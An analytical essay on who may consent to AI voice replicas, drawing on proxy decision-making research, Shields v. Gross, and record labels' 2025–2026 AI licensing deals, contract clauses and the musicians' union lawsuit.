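Asking the person to approve each use is also slow. Rothman's test for licenses is so strict that it rules out some products even when the person herself wants them. Suppose Ines agreed to let the AI firm's customers make her replica sing any lyrics they typed. If they made 10,000 songs a day and each took her a minute to review, one day's songs would take about 167 hours. She could have ongoing control only by setting rules in advance, such as a ban on political songs, and keeping the power to shut the service down. This arrangement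 is reasonable, but she would still be accepting words she had never seen, which Rothman wanted to prevent.

The common compromise is to let people license their likeness but never assign it. Nebraska's statute already barred transfers when Rothman surveyed the law in 2012. People can still make deals under this compromise, which addresses much of the complaint about paternalism, and the delay is shorter if one license can cover a whole category of uses. But a ban on assignment achieves little by itself, because a company can draft an exclusive, worldwide license that lasts forever, which Rothman warned Congress would have the same effect as a sale. The compromise also needs limits on time and use, like those in the bill that the performers' union and the studios support, though even with them the singer who needs 150,000 this year can't raise it.

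The compromise also doesn't help people who can no longer sign anything. Rothman asked Congress to deal with the dead separately, partly because replicas of dead stars could take work from living performers. Anyone may copy a dead singer if the right ends at death, but if it continues and nobody else can consent, no one may copy her unless she agreed while alive.

The law could give relatives the power to refuse a replica but not to permit one. That would keep a dead singer out of advertisements she would have hated. It would also block an album she had planned with her family but never signed a contract for. A living singer with advanced dementia could lose such a project in the same way. In both cases, the rule that only she can consent would prevent what she wanted, and Rothman's argument for self-control does not adequately address this problem. The German court let someone else decide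 for the dead, but required that person to follow the dead person's wishes.

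## The view that a representative may consent if bound by the person's wishes

A third view extends the rule that the German court applied to Marlene Dietrich's daughter. On this view, a representative may consent to a replica only if she owes duties to the person copied and decides as that person would want. Her power to sign is more like a guardian's than an owner's. If she uses it for her own purposes, the contract may still be valid, but it does not count as consent by the person copied.

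Doctors and lawyers worked out most of this view long before voice cloning existed. Medical ethics has rules for how a proxy should decide, and the law has rules to stop proxies from using their role for personal gain.

### Instructions, substituted judgment, best interests

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed a general theory of how to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the prevailing order in the literature. The proxy first looks for an advance directive, meaning instructions the patient left while he could still decide. If none fits the situation, she uses substituted judgment, drawing on his past decisions and values. She uses his best interests only if she knows too little about him for substituted judgment, or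 if he has never been able to decide for himself.

Suppose Ines has a stroke at fifty and can no longer understand a contract, and her brother holds her power of attorney. She once wrote that she wanted no replica of her voice in advertisements, so he should refuse a car company that asks for one, however much it offers. Then a producer asks to use her cloned voice to repair a damaged concert recording, which her note doesn't cover. The brother remembers that she let engineers correct her pitch on two albums but wouldn't let them build a verse she had never sung. He might reasonably allow the repair if it restores notes she sang that night, and refuse it if the producer wants a new ending.

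*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper on decisions for children, separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the proxy ought to make the same decision. Ines's brother might misjudge what she would have decided, or he might know that she would refuse and sign anyway because he needs the money.

For small children, the best-interests standard often means asking what a reasonable person would want. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a child who cannot weigh a complicated choice may still care a great deal about painting or dancing, and a proxy should take this into account. If a nine-year-old loves singing but hates hearing recordings of herself, knowing this can help her parents decide about a voice replica, even though she could not understand the license.

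Dementia raises a different problem, because the person may come to want something she used to reject. Suppose Ines always said she would hate to hear a machine sing in her voice, but now, in a care home, she is delighted when her brother plays her a replica of it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that once someone has lost the capacity for autonomy, her earlier wishes should govern. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a person who can still value things keeps her authority over how others treat her, even if she needs help to act on those values. With a replica, a representative can often avoid choosing between these views. Ines's brother can play it to her in her room and still refuse to release it, since her pleasure doesn't depend on strangers hearing it.

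### Loyalty and disclosure

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person and must put that person's interests ahead of her own. Agents, trustees and guardians are the standard examples in US and English law. The duty of loyalty forbids them to make a hidden profit from the role, or to act where their own interests conflict with it, unless the other person agrees after hearing the facts. The duty of disclosure requires them to give that person the information needed to make the decision.

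If the AI firm offers Ines's agent 10,000 on the side for getting her signature, he has to tell her. If he doesn't and she finds out, a court can make him hand over the money even if the license was good for her. The rule is strict because she could rarely prove that the payment had changed his advice. He can keep his ordinary commission because she agreed to it, though it still gives him a reason to like replica deals more than she does.

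Owning the right to replicate Ines's voice does not by itself give a record company either duty. Owners may generally use what they own for their own benefit, just as someone who buys a house needn't ask what the seller wants done with the kitchen. The company must keep to its contract and pay her royalties. US law also reads a duty of good faith into contracts, but this mainly stops one side from cheating the other out of the bargain they made. It does not require the company to turn down a profitable deal because Ines would hate it, or to tell her that an offer has arrived.

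But an owner can take on such duties. A trustee, for example, legally owns the trust property but must manage it for someone else. Ines could transfer her replica rights to a trustee along with a letter of wishes, or her record contract could make the company hold them on similar terms. A company would presumably pay less for a right it could use only as she would want.

An outsider can't easily tell whether a representative has been loyal. If Ines's agent has the authority to sign licenses, he can often bind her even when he breaches his duty to her, provided the AI firm had no reason to suspect him. She could sue him, but by then the firm's customers would be using her voice.

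### How often proxies guess right

A loyal proxy still has to know what the person wants. Medical researchers have tested many times whether proxies do, usually by asking patients what treatment they would choose in an imaginary scenario and separately asking each patient's proxy to predict the answer.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler gathered 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68 percent of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than relatives whom the law would appoint by default, and proxies who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who hadn't.

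A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a similar figure. It covered 34 relevant papers, 26 of which examined how well proxies knew the patient's preferences or values. Among the results given as percentages, accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent.

The studies in this review have conflicting results on whether talking helps proxies predict patients' wishes. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs led by Sulmasy, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high when the patient had talked to the proxy in detail about end-of-life care. A 2009 study of 2,750 pairs led by Moorman found no gain from such conversations. Talking may also make proxies overconfident. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier research suggests that these discussions mainly reduce the number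 of proxies who admit they don't know.

Showing the proxy what the decision involves might improve predictions more. In a study of 14 pairs from the same review, every proxy who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. A study this small can't establish much, but it would be easy to run a similar test with replicas. An AI firm could play Ines's brother three songs in her cloned voice before asking him to sign anything.

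Some of the errors come from the proxies' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and that differences in how much risk each partner would accept might explain some wrong answers. Other errors occur because patients change their minds, so even a proxy who remembered an old conversation perfectly would get some patients wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their minds unpredictably.

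High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and proxies whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. They agreed 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of each group chose the drug, so strangers paired at random would have agreed about 95 percent of the time.

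The same researchers then asked about joining a randomized trial instead of taking the drug, and this was much less popular. Only 43 of the 200 patients wanted to join. The proxies said yes for 27 patients, 18 of whom had said no.

### Borrowing the 68 percent

Replicas may resemble the trial more than the drug, since many people would turn them down. The 68 percent in the following example comes from medicine and doesn't measure how well managers or relatives know a singer's views on AI.

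Suppose 30 of 100 people would agree to a certain replica and 70 would refuse, and that proxies are right 68 percent of the time in both groups. The proxies correctly say yes for about 20 of the 30 (0.68 × 30 = 20.4) and wrongly say yes for about 22 of the 70 (0.32 × 70 = 22.4). The AI firm receives about 43 permissions, and slightly more than half of them are wrong.

The result depends heavily on how popular the replica is:

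| People in 100 who would agree | Proxies who say yes | Of these, people who would have refused | Share of permissions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| 30 | 43 | 22 | 52% |
| 60 | 54 | 13 | 24% |

With proxies this accurate, a yes is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 32 percent of people would agree. In the middle row, a firm that refused everyone without asking a proxy would match the wishes of 70 people, two more than the proxies would. For only a tenth of the permissions in that row to be wrong, proxies would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time.

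The real proxies in the stroke trial were more likely to refuse wrongly than to consent wrongly. They recognized only 9 of the 43 patients who wanted to join, and wrongly enrolled 18 of the 157 who didn't. Proxies who were equally cautious about replicas would say yes for about 14 of the 100 people in the middle row, and about 8 of those 14 would have refused. Caution therefore reduces the number of unwanted replicas without making any single permission much more reliable. The stroke proxies also had nothing to gain from saying yes, whereas a proxy with a share of the fee may lean toward consent.

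### Predicting a person's wishes with software

If relatives are bad at guessing what a patient would want, a computer might do better. Shalowitz and his coauthors tested a simple rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. It used no information about the patient as an individual. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and proxies were right in 78.4 percent on the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average.

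Critics objected that a prediction based on other people does not respect the patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model, which they called a kind of "digital psychological twin", would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strongly she felt about each.

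The later tests are encouraging but limited. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were up to 70.6 percent accurate and did better than the participants' partners, but they were not language models trained on personal writings.

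In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict further choices by the same patient. It was right about 70 percent of the time. In a follow-up on kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), accuracy rose from 75.5 percent with one earlier choice to 80 percent with five. The researchers generated these synthetic patients' choices from statistical patterns in real patients' answers, and real people's choices may be less regular. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better.

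Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) try to answer critics' many objections in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, doubted that a language model could understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative who knows that Grandpa refused a treatment can respect his refusal without knowing why. That seems right, but reasons matter when the new case differs from the old one. Ines's brother could decide about the concert recording only because he had some idea of why she had objected to the invented verse.

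Starke and Jox also worried that the model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better training could solve. Until it is solved, the model is most likely to misrepresent people with unusual views, who would also find a personal predictor most useful.

Others have pointed out that people show a curated version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest interviews and questionnaires as alternative sources. The problem is worse for a famous singer than for most patients, because a publicist may have written the singer's posts.

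A model of someone's mind built from her private emails also needs consent. For patients who never gave it, Earp and colleagues list a proxy's consent as one option, without endorsing it. Using this option for replicas would be circular, because the AI firm would need a proxy's permission to build one imitation of Ines in order to find out whether she would have permitted another.

Of 26 experienced proxies interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what he would have chosen. A major theme of the interviews was that proxies, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. This is awkward for the theory of substituted judgment because the view comes from people who have made such decisions.

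According to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), no hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor by October 2025, 18 years after researchers first proposed one. An AI firm could deploy one much sooner, because a wrong prediction wouldn't kill anyone. But the firm would profit from a yes, and it would choose the data and the wording of the question. The firm can ask Ines herself if she is well, and a prediction that she wouldn't mind could at most be evidence for her brother to consider.

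### *Shields v. Gross*

Parents usually know a child better than any agent does, and the law gives them wide powers to decide for her. Brooke Shields's lawsuit over her childhood photographs tested what happens when the child later disagrees.

In 1975, when Brooke Shields was ten and working as a model, she posed nude in a bathtub for a series of photographs financed by Playboy Press, for a fee of $450. Her mother, Teri Shields, signed two consent forms that let the photographer, and anyone acting with his permission, use the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever". The forms also covered pictures in which the girl might be "distorted in character, or form", and waived any right to inspect the results. According to the facts quoted in the University of Oregon's *Shields v. Gross* (1983), both mother and daughter knew that larger-than-life enlargements were displayed in the windows of a shop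 on Fifth Avenue.

In 1980 Shields learned that some of the photographs had appeared in a French magazine. She tried to buy the negatives, and the next year she sued to stop the photographer from using the pictures again. The trial court found that the consents did not limit when or how he could use them. It barred him only from selling them to pornographic publications, which he had agreed not to do. An appeals court then barred him from using them in advertising or trade at all.

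New York's highest court removed that wider ban in 1983, by four votes to three. Judge Simons accepted that under the common law a child could cancel a contract, even one someone else had made for her. But a New York privacy statute allowed the commercial use of a child's picture with a parent's written consent, and the majority read this as making that consent binding on the child. Shields was seventeen when the court ruled, and because the forms had no end date, they would still bind her as an adult.

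Simons also wrote that an industry that depended on child models needed certainty. Another statute let judges approve the contracts of child actors and musicians, but he thought this impractical for models, who went from session to session for modest fees. He thought the legislature could reasonably rely on parents to judge what was best for their child. A parent who wanted limits could write them into the form.

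Judge Jasen dissented in *Shields v. Gross*. He stressed that Shields was trying only to stop future use, not to undo anything the photographer had already earned. He argued that the statute required a parent's signature on the assumption that the parent would protect the child, and that the child needed a remedy if the parent instead exploited her or failed to guard her interests. In his view, the reply that the mother could have limited her consent "avoids the issue", because the child had no control over what her mother wrote.

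He also compared the forms with the agreements that New York did make binding on children. One was a student loan, which plainly benefited the borrower. Another was a child performer's contract, which the law generally limited to three years, and a judge who had approved it could revoke that approval if the work was harming the child. On the majority's reading, child models had lost the right to cancel without gaining a judge's oversight.

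Neither opinion examined who had kept the $450 or why Teri Shields had signed, so the case is poor evidence that she put money before her daughter, but better evidence that a court can enforce a parent's consent without examining such questions. Under the majority's rule, a mother who had thought hard about her daughter's future would have bound her child just as firmly as one who had sold the pictures to pay a gambling debt. The middle view would treat their consent differently. It would also raise the question of whether unlimited permission could ever be in a ten-year-old's interests, given that she would soon be old enough to decide for herself.

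Jefferson (1984), in *Mother Knows Best*, suggested changing the legislation to protect children in Shields's position, and the current NO FAKES Act has a clause for minors. If children could cancel a parent's consent when they grew up, photographers would probably pay less for pictures they might have to withdraw, and some families would lose work. These losses should be smaller with a replica than with a photograph, because the company could keep selling the songs it had already made and stop making new ones when the child turned eighteen, unless she agreed to continue.

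### Where medicine is a poor guide

A medical proxy has no further say once the patient wakes up and can understand the question. Most people whose voices AI firms want to copy can already decide for themselves, so under the middle view a representative's role is limited to bringing the person the offer, explaining it, disclosing his own share and reporting the answer. An agent with written instructions covering the exact use can act on them without asking the person each time, but an agent who is only confident that the person would be pleased should ask first.

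A decision about a replica can also generally wait, and refusing the replica usually leaves the person as she was. A patient who has stopped breathing, however, will die while the family deliberates, so doctors may have to accept a guess that is right 68 percent of the time.

How sure a proxy should be before saying yes depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a wrong yes is *k* times as bad for the represented person as a wrong no, and *q* is the probability that she would agree. Saying yes has an expected loss of *k*(1 − *q*), and saying no has an expected loss of *q*, so yes is the better choice only if *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If an unwanted replica is four times as bad as a missed opportunity, the proxy should be more than 80 percent sure. In the example where 30 of 100 people would agree, a proxy's yes is right only 48 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent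 needed even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Refusing can also do harm. The fee might pay for Ines's care after her stroke, or the musicians who worked with her on an unfinished album might be too old to wait. A terminally ill singer who longed to hear her last songs completed would never get another chance. If she had left demos, lyrics and messages to her producer about how the album should sound, her brother could be much more than 80 percent sure of what she wanted. In that case, the middle view works better than the rule that only she can consent.

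The comparison with medicine may also overstate or understate how well proxies know people's views on replicas. Most adults have heard of life support, while few singers over fifty have told their families what an AI should be allowed to do with their voices. On the other hand, a long career leaves a record of offers accepted and refused, which most patients lack. A manager who watched Ines turn down three perfume advertisements knows something useful about how she would respond to a fourth, but much less about whether she would let strangers type lyrics for her replica to sing.

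The best-interests standard carries over least well, at least for adults. Doctors can often agree that less pain is better than more, but there is no similar agreement about whether a singer is better off accepting 25,000 to have a synthetic version of herself in other people's songs or refusing it. A proxy who knows nothing about the singer's wishes has little reason to consent unless the singer badly needs the money, and a dead performer's family cannot cite that need.

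Ines could spare her brother most of this by writing her instructions now. Few patients leave such instructions, partly because nobody can foresee every illness and partly because people dislike thinking about their own deaths. Listing the songs, products and causes her voice may never be used for would be more cheerful, and she could revise the list whenever she received an offer she hadn't thought of.

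## Whether record companies choose what musicians would choose

The disagreement between these three views would matter little if rights holders nearly always chose what the person copied would have chosen. Music offers the most evidence on whether they do. Since October 2025, the big record companies have signed several AI deals, and musicians have fought the companies over the terms in public, in contract talks and in court.

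### Who holds what

A record company usually owns its artists' recordings but, as with Ines, not the right to imitate the artists unless the contract grants it. According to *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on the artists' advocacy blog The Trichordist, this is true even when the recording is a work for hire, which US law treats as the company's own creation.

In a Billboard article carried by the radio station WSTW, a veteran manager, speaking anonymously, said that a major label generally has exclusive rights to an artist's name, likeness and voice while the contract runs. The label might therefore object if the artist licensed her own clone to an AI firm. A source at a major label told Billboard that some of its contracts had included such rights, in connection with recordings, for years, but that in practice the company wouldn't license an artist's voice for a voice model without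 the artist. If both are right, the label can block a clone under the contract, and the artist can block one because the label would rather not act without her.

Most records also contain the work of session musicians, whom a label or producer hires to play on someone else's recording. Ines can telephone her label, but the violinist on her second album may not know which company owns the recording now.

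### The deals since October 2025

In 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two AI firms whose software generates songs from written prompts. The record companies alleged that both firms had copied huge numbers of recordings without permission. Several of the later deals came from settlements of those lawsuits.

Universal settled first, on October 29, 2025. According to Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, Universal licensed recordings and songs to Udio for a new subscription service, with a model trained on "licensed and authorized" music. Press reports call the service Starstruck. Users will pick an artist and a recording, then make a cover, remix, reworking or new track from them. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*,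 users can do this only with artists who have opted in.

Warner announced its own agreement with Udio on November 19. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls it an opt-in licensing deal. Days later Warner became the first major to settle with Suno. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that month that artists could choose whether to opt in to any use of their music in AI-generated songs.

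Klay, a Los Angeles startup, announced agreements with all three majors the day after the Warner and Udio deal. According to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025), the announcement gave few details beyond a promise to respect "the rights of artists, songwriters, and rightsholders". CMS cites a press report that the agreements give Klay access to the majors' catalogs to train its models. The promise would be harder to keep if artists and rights holders wanted different things.

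Universal's agreement with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs followed on September 10, 2026. According to ElevenLabs (2026), the two companies plan a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" with music from "participating artists and songwriters". The announcement does not specify how artists join or whether ElevenLabs may train on the recordings of those who don't.

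Smaller companies have made similar deals, but in an "opt-in" deal the label may be the one that chooses, rather than the artist. When the music company BMG licensed more than three million songs and recordings to Suno in August 2026, the terms required artists and songwriters to opt in, according to InterSpace Distribution. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, has made its deals with Udio and Spotify optional for its members. Those members are labels, so an independent singer could be included in the Udio deal because her label opted in. InterSpace Distribution says the industry is building its consent systems "inside rights administration rather than inside artist dashboards."

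### Asked about clones, included in training

The majors have said they will ask artists before allowing voice clones and mashups under these deals. But for general AI training, "the plan seems to be to opt everyone in by default", according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists 'new use' clause in union agreement doesn't mean musicians* (2026). The company would then include an artist unless she objected, and it is unclear whether objecting would achieve anything.

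In April 2026 Billboard published an investigation of AI terms in record contracts. According to the summary in *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (Wieduwilt, 2026), Kyncl and a senior Universal executive had promised an opt-in for the songs a model produces but had promised nothing about the recordings used to train it. Jason Boyarski, a music lawyer, told Billboard that some labels already take the position that they "technically don't need special approvals to train."

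It is reasonable to draw the line between training and cloning, because training requires copies of recordings that the company owns, while a clone requires rights that it may not have. This line also roughly matches a moral difference. If the AI firm's customers can make a synthetic Ines sing their lyrics, listeners may take the words as hers. But when a general model is trained on millions of recordings that include her albums, a customer who asks for a sad waltz will ordinarily get a song that nobody connects with her.

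But "ordinarily" matters, because outputs can resemble a famous recording even when the prompt names no performer. The labels' own 2024 complaints described one such prompt, for 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist", which produced 29 outputs that evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) now quotes this example against the labels. Resembling a famous recording isn't quite the same as cloning the singer's voice, and a licensed service might block such results. But an artist who refused a clone would then depend on how well the filter works, and she can't inspect it.

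Training AI models on music can also hurt musicians even if the models imitate none of them. The same complaint cites the streaming service Deezer, which reported in April 2026 that it received almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 percent of new uploads. The effect on royalties may be much smaller, since upload counts don't measure how much people listen. Still, a session guitarist could reasonably care more about losing work to a general model than about whether it might one day sound like her.

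### What the new contracts contain

Billboard's investigation quoted contracts from three companies. The clearest clause, from the Sony-owned dance label B1 Recordings, gave the label "unlimited, exclusive rights" to feed the recording to generative AI, according to AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*. The clause also covered analyzing the recording for patterns and trends, which it called AI training. An October 2025 contract gave the French distributor Believe permission to license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models".

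BMG's German distribution contract has a clause headed "AI Right". Music AI Partners' *AI Clauses Are the New 360 Deals* (2026) reports that the clause lets BMG use the music as training data and make AI-based adaptations of it, but that the contract bars the artist from delivering tracks made with AI. BMG may have a good commercial reason for the ban, such as doubt about who would own those tracks.

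In one of these negotiations, in March 2026, Jimmy Hession, who manages the producer Paul Harris, objected to the B1 clause and obtained a right for Harris to approve AI uses. The right does not apply if Sony grants someone a blanket license to "all or a significant portion" of its catalog. An AI firm that wants to train a general model will usually ask for such a license, so Harris can veto only narrower requests, which he is less likely to get.

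Explicit training clauses have appeared mostly in Germany and France. Music AI Partners, a consultancy that sells contract reviews to the industry, attributes this to laws that make labels list each right they acquire. American contracts tend to use broad grants instead, and the lawyer Colin Morrissey told Billboard that explicit training clauses were still rare in major-label deals in the United States. Even without such a clause, other lawyers told Billboard, the usual blanket licensing language might already be enough for a label to include an artist's work in training without asking.

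A handful of contracts can show that such clauses exist but not how common they are. A company may also choose not to use the power a clause gives it. BMG has its "AI Right" but asked artists to opt in to the Suno deal, and Believe says it also works by opt-in. An artist can't tell from the outside whether a company that gave itself the power to decide alone intends to use it, and the company's next owner may have different intentions.

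### The letter from 31 organizations

On June 22, 2026, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers published the European Music Managers Alliance's open letter *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. The signatories included the Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters, and the Music Artists Coalition, which the American manager Irving Azoff founded. They complained that labels and music publishers were sending artists with existing contracts letters saying they would be opted in to AI uses by default, "with little actual choice offered". They also complained that new contracts included AI clauses as a standard condition of signing.

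The groups asked for active and specific consent to each use, with a stated duration and a way to withdraw. They wanted artists to be able to refuse without penalty, and to know what percentage the creator, the label and the AI company would each get. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said that labels had spent years telling AI firms to ask permission before using music, and that artists now wanted "the same courtesy" from their labels. "These rights are not yours to sell," she said, in a statement that Music Business Worldwide published with the letter.

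The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies worldwide, answered that its members were "leading the fight to protect artists' and songwriters' rights". It said they had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licenses that would bring artists revenue. These efforts concern what AI firms owe the music industry. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) observes that the IFPI was still ignoring the argument inside the industry over whether labels can include their artists' work in AI deals on their own authority and who gets the money. The IFPI's published reply did not deny that labels had sent the letters.

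The signatories have a stake in this, since many of them represent managers, who usually earn a commission. They asked AI companies to approach artists first, "where applicable, through their managers". That would replace one intermediary with another, though an artist can dismiss her manager more easily than she can leave her label. The signatories also named no company that had sent a default letter and gave no figures for how many artists had received one.

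The groups also overstated their legal case. Artists do hold many of the rights the letter lists, such as image and personality rights, but these don't obviously give them a say over copies of recordings they don't own. On general training, the groups' argument about what labels should do is stronger than their argument about what labels are allowed to do.

### The musicians' lawsuit

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents instrumentalists and other music workers, such as arrangers and copyists, across the United States and Canada. On June 5, 2026, it sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York. Its claim rests on the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which sets the terms on which the major labels hire its members.

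The disputed clause, Article 21(a), covers what the agreement calls "new use". If a violinist played on a record in 1998 and the label now licenses that record for a car commercial, the label must pay her as if she had recorded music for the commercial, at the rate in the union's current agreement for commercials. The clause applies to recordings made since January 1954. For some uses, including video games, other paragraphs instead give the musicians a percentage of the label's licensing revenue. The label must also notify the union of the recording, the performers, the intended use and the company receiving the license.

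According to the AFM, AI training is a new use, and the agreement covers thousands of the recordings that Universal and Warner licensed to Suno and Udio. The union accuses the labels of paying the musicians nothing and refusing to identify the recordings. It makes many of its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but lacks direct knowledge. It has little choice, because the licenses are confidential and the missing information is part of what it is suing over.

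Warner answers that the AFM has no agreement on AI training. Under Article 21(a), the label must look up the rate for the new purpose, and Warner says that where no rate exists the clause "has nothing to point to". Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". Both companies think the union should seek AI payments in its current contract talks, and Warner accuses it of using the court to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

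The labels' argument is fairly persuasive as a reading of the payment formula. The formula refers to an agreement that would be in effect for the new purpose, and a court can't easily apply a rate that nobody has set. But this reading gives musicians the least protection against the uses that were hardest for them to foresee. Making Scene's *There Are Humans Inside the WAV File* reports the union's reply that the clause would make little sense if it had to wait for a separate agreement each time. The labels' argument also applies less directly to the duty to notify, since Warner doesn't need a pay rate to list the recordings it licensed. The AFM could conceivably get that list even if it lost its claim for payment.

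The judge, Edgardo Ramos, let the union file an amended complaint on July 24 and allowed the labels to seek dismissal. As of September 15, both sides had filed their arguments and Ramos was considering them, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to hand over the licenses. Sony isn't a defendant because it hadn't settled with Suno or Udio.

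The contract talks have run alongside the lawsuit. The American Federation of Musicians' *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay* (2026) describes a rally the union held in Times Square to support its negotiators. In October the union began a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. The talks were due to resume on November 3 with the three majors and Disney's Hollywood Records. The AFM wants a contract that lets musicians approve or reject AI uses of their performances, which it can't get from the lawsuit. Article 21 requires a label to pay and notify the violinist, but it has never given her the right to refuse a use such as the car commercial.

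The case is therefore good evidence of a conflict over money and disclosure, but weak evidence about replicas. A model trained on a thousand violin parts doesn't normally imitate one identifiable violinist, and the union doesn't allege that either label has licensed a clone of anyone.

Singers have done better under a separate contract between the same four companies and SAG-AFTRA. HITS Daily Double's *SAG-AFTRA, RECORD LABELS REACH PACT COVERING AI* reports that it requires "clear and conspicuous consent" and minimum pay. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025), a label must give 48 hours' notice of any session held to create a digital replica and pay for the session as work. If a label releases a song with a wholly synthetic voice, it must pay streaming royalties into a fund as though a human had sung it, which reduces what the label saves by not hiring a singer. The contract, which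 runs until December 31, 2026, suggests that the labels can accept specific consent for replicas, at least when a union has bargained for it.

### Who gets the money

Universal and Warner have not published how they will divide the income from their AI deals. Houghton writes that the labels keep all of it, but gives no source. Universal says it plans for its agreements with Udio to earn money for artists and songwriters too. Complete Music Update expects the majors to decide by themselves what to pay artists, and to offer session musicians nothing.

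A percentage alone wouldn't determine what an artist receives. Manatt, a law firm with a partner on the Music Artists Coalition's board, asks whether artists will be able to audit the payments and whether labels will count AI income toward recoupment, in which a label recovers an artist's advance before paying her royalties. Suppose Ines still has 100,000 to recoup and her share of the AI income is 4,000 a year. If the label applies that income to her balance and nothing else reduces it, her royalty statements will show AI earnings for 25 years before she gets any of the money.

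Symphonic, a distributor for independent artists, does publish its terms. Artists who join its AI licensing program get 80 percent of the net revenue and Symphonic keeps 20, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026). At that split, Ines would have gained from the hypothetical clone deal that left her 15,000 worse off when her label took three quarters. But labels usually risk more money on an artist than distributors do, so the majors are unlikely to match Symphonic's split.

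Symphonic's program is voluntary, but an artist who joins has to include everything in her account, and she can't freely leave during her distribution agreement. Licenses already granted may continue after the agreement ends, and she can't undo a model's past training on her music. There is no guaranteed minimum payment, so her 80 percent share could be very small even if her contribution to a model is permanent.

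### Where the companies and the artists agree

The labels deserve credit for there being any money to argue about. Few artists could have afforded to sue Suno or found out what it had copied. Universal and its fellow plaintiffs began that case with 560 recordings, learned through the court process that Suno had used "millions", and asked in May 2026 to add 61,026 works. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony has brought a second suit of its own over thousands of recordings. Companies and artists have agreed from the start that AI firms should pay for music.

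Their interests also overlap in the streaming market. If AI songs take listeners away from Ines, she and her label both lose income, so the label has some reason not to license a competitor too cheaply. That reason weakens if the AI firm pays the label a large sum up front and Ines receives little of it.

Labels can also argue that licensed training depends on including artists by default. In June 2026 ARIA (2026), which represents the Australian record industry, was resisting technology executive Scott Farquhar's proposal to exempt AI training from copyright. Its head, Annabelle Herd, said that an AI company could license around 80 percent of the world's recordings through four deals, with the three majors and Merlin, and that "you don't need a million signatures." An artist who dislikes her label's deal might still prefer it if AI firms would otherwise win the right to train for free.

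Even if AI firms don't need to find every artist, a label could still ask its own artists, perhaps when it sends their royalty statements. Some would be hard to trace and others would never reply, so the catalog it could license would have gaps. BMG accepted such gaps in its deal with Suno.

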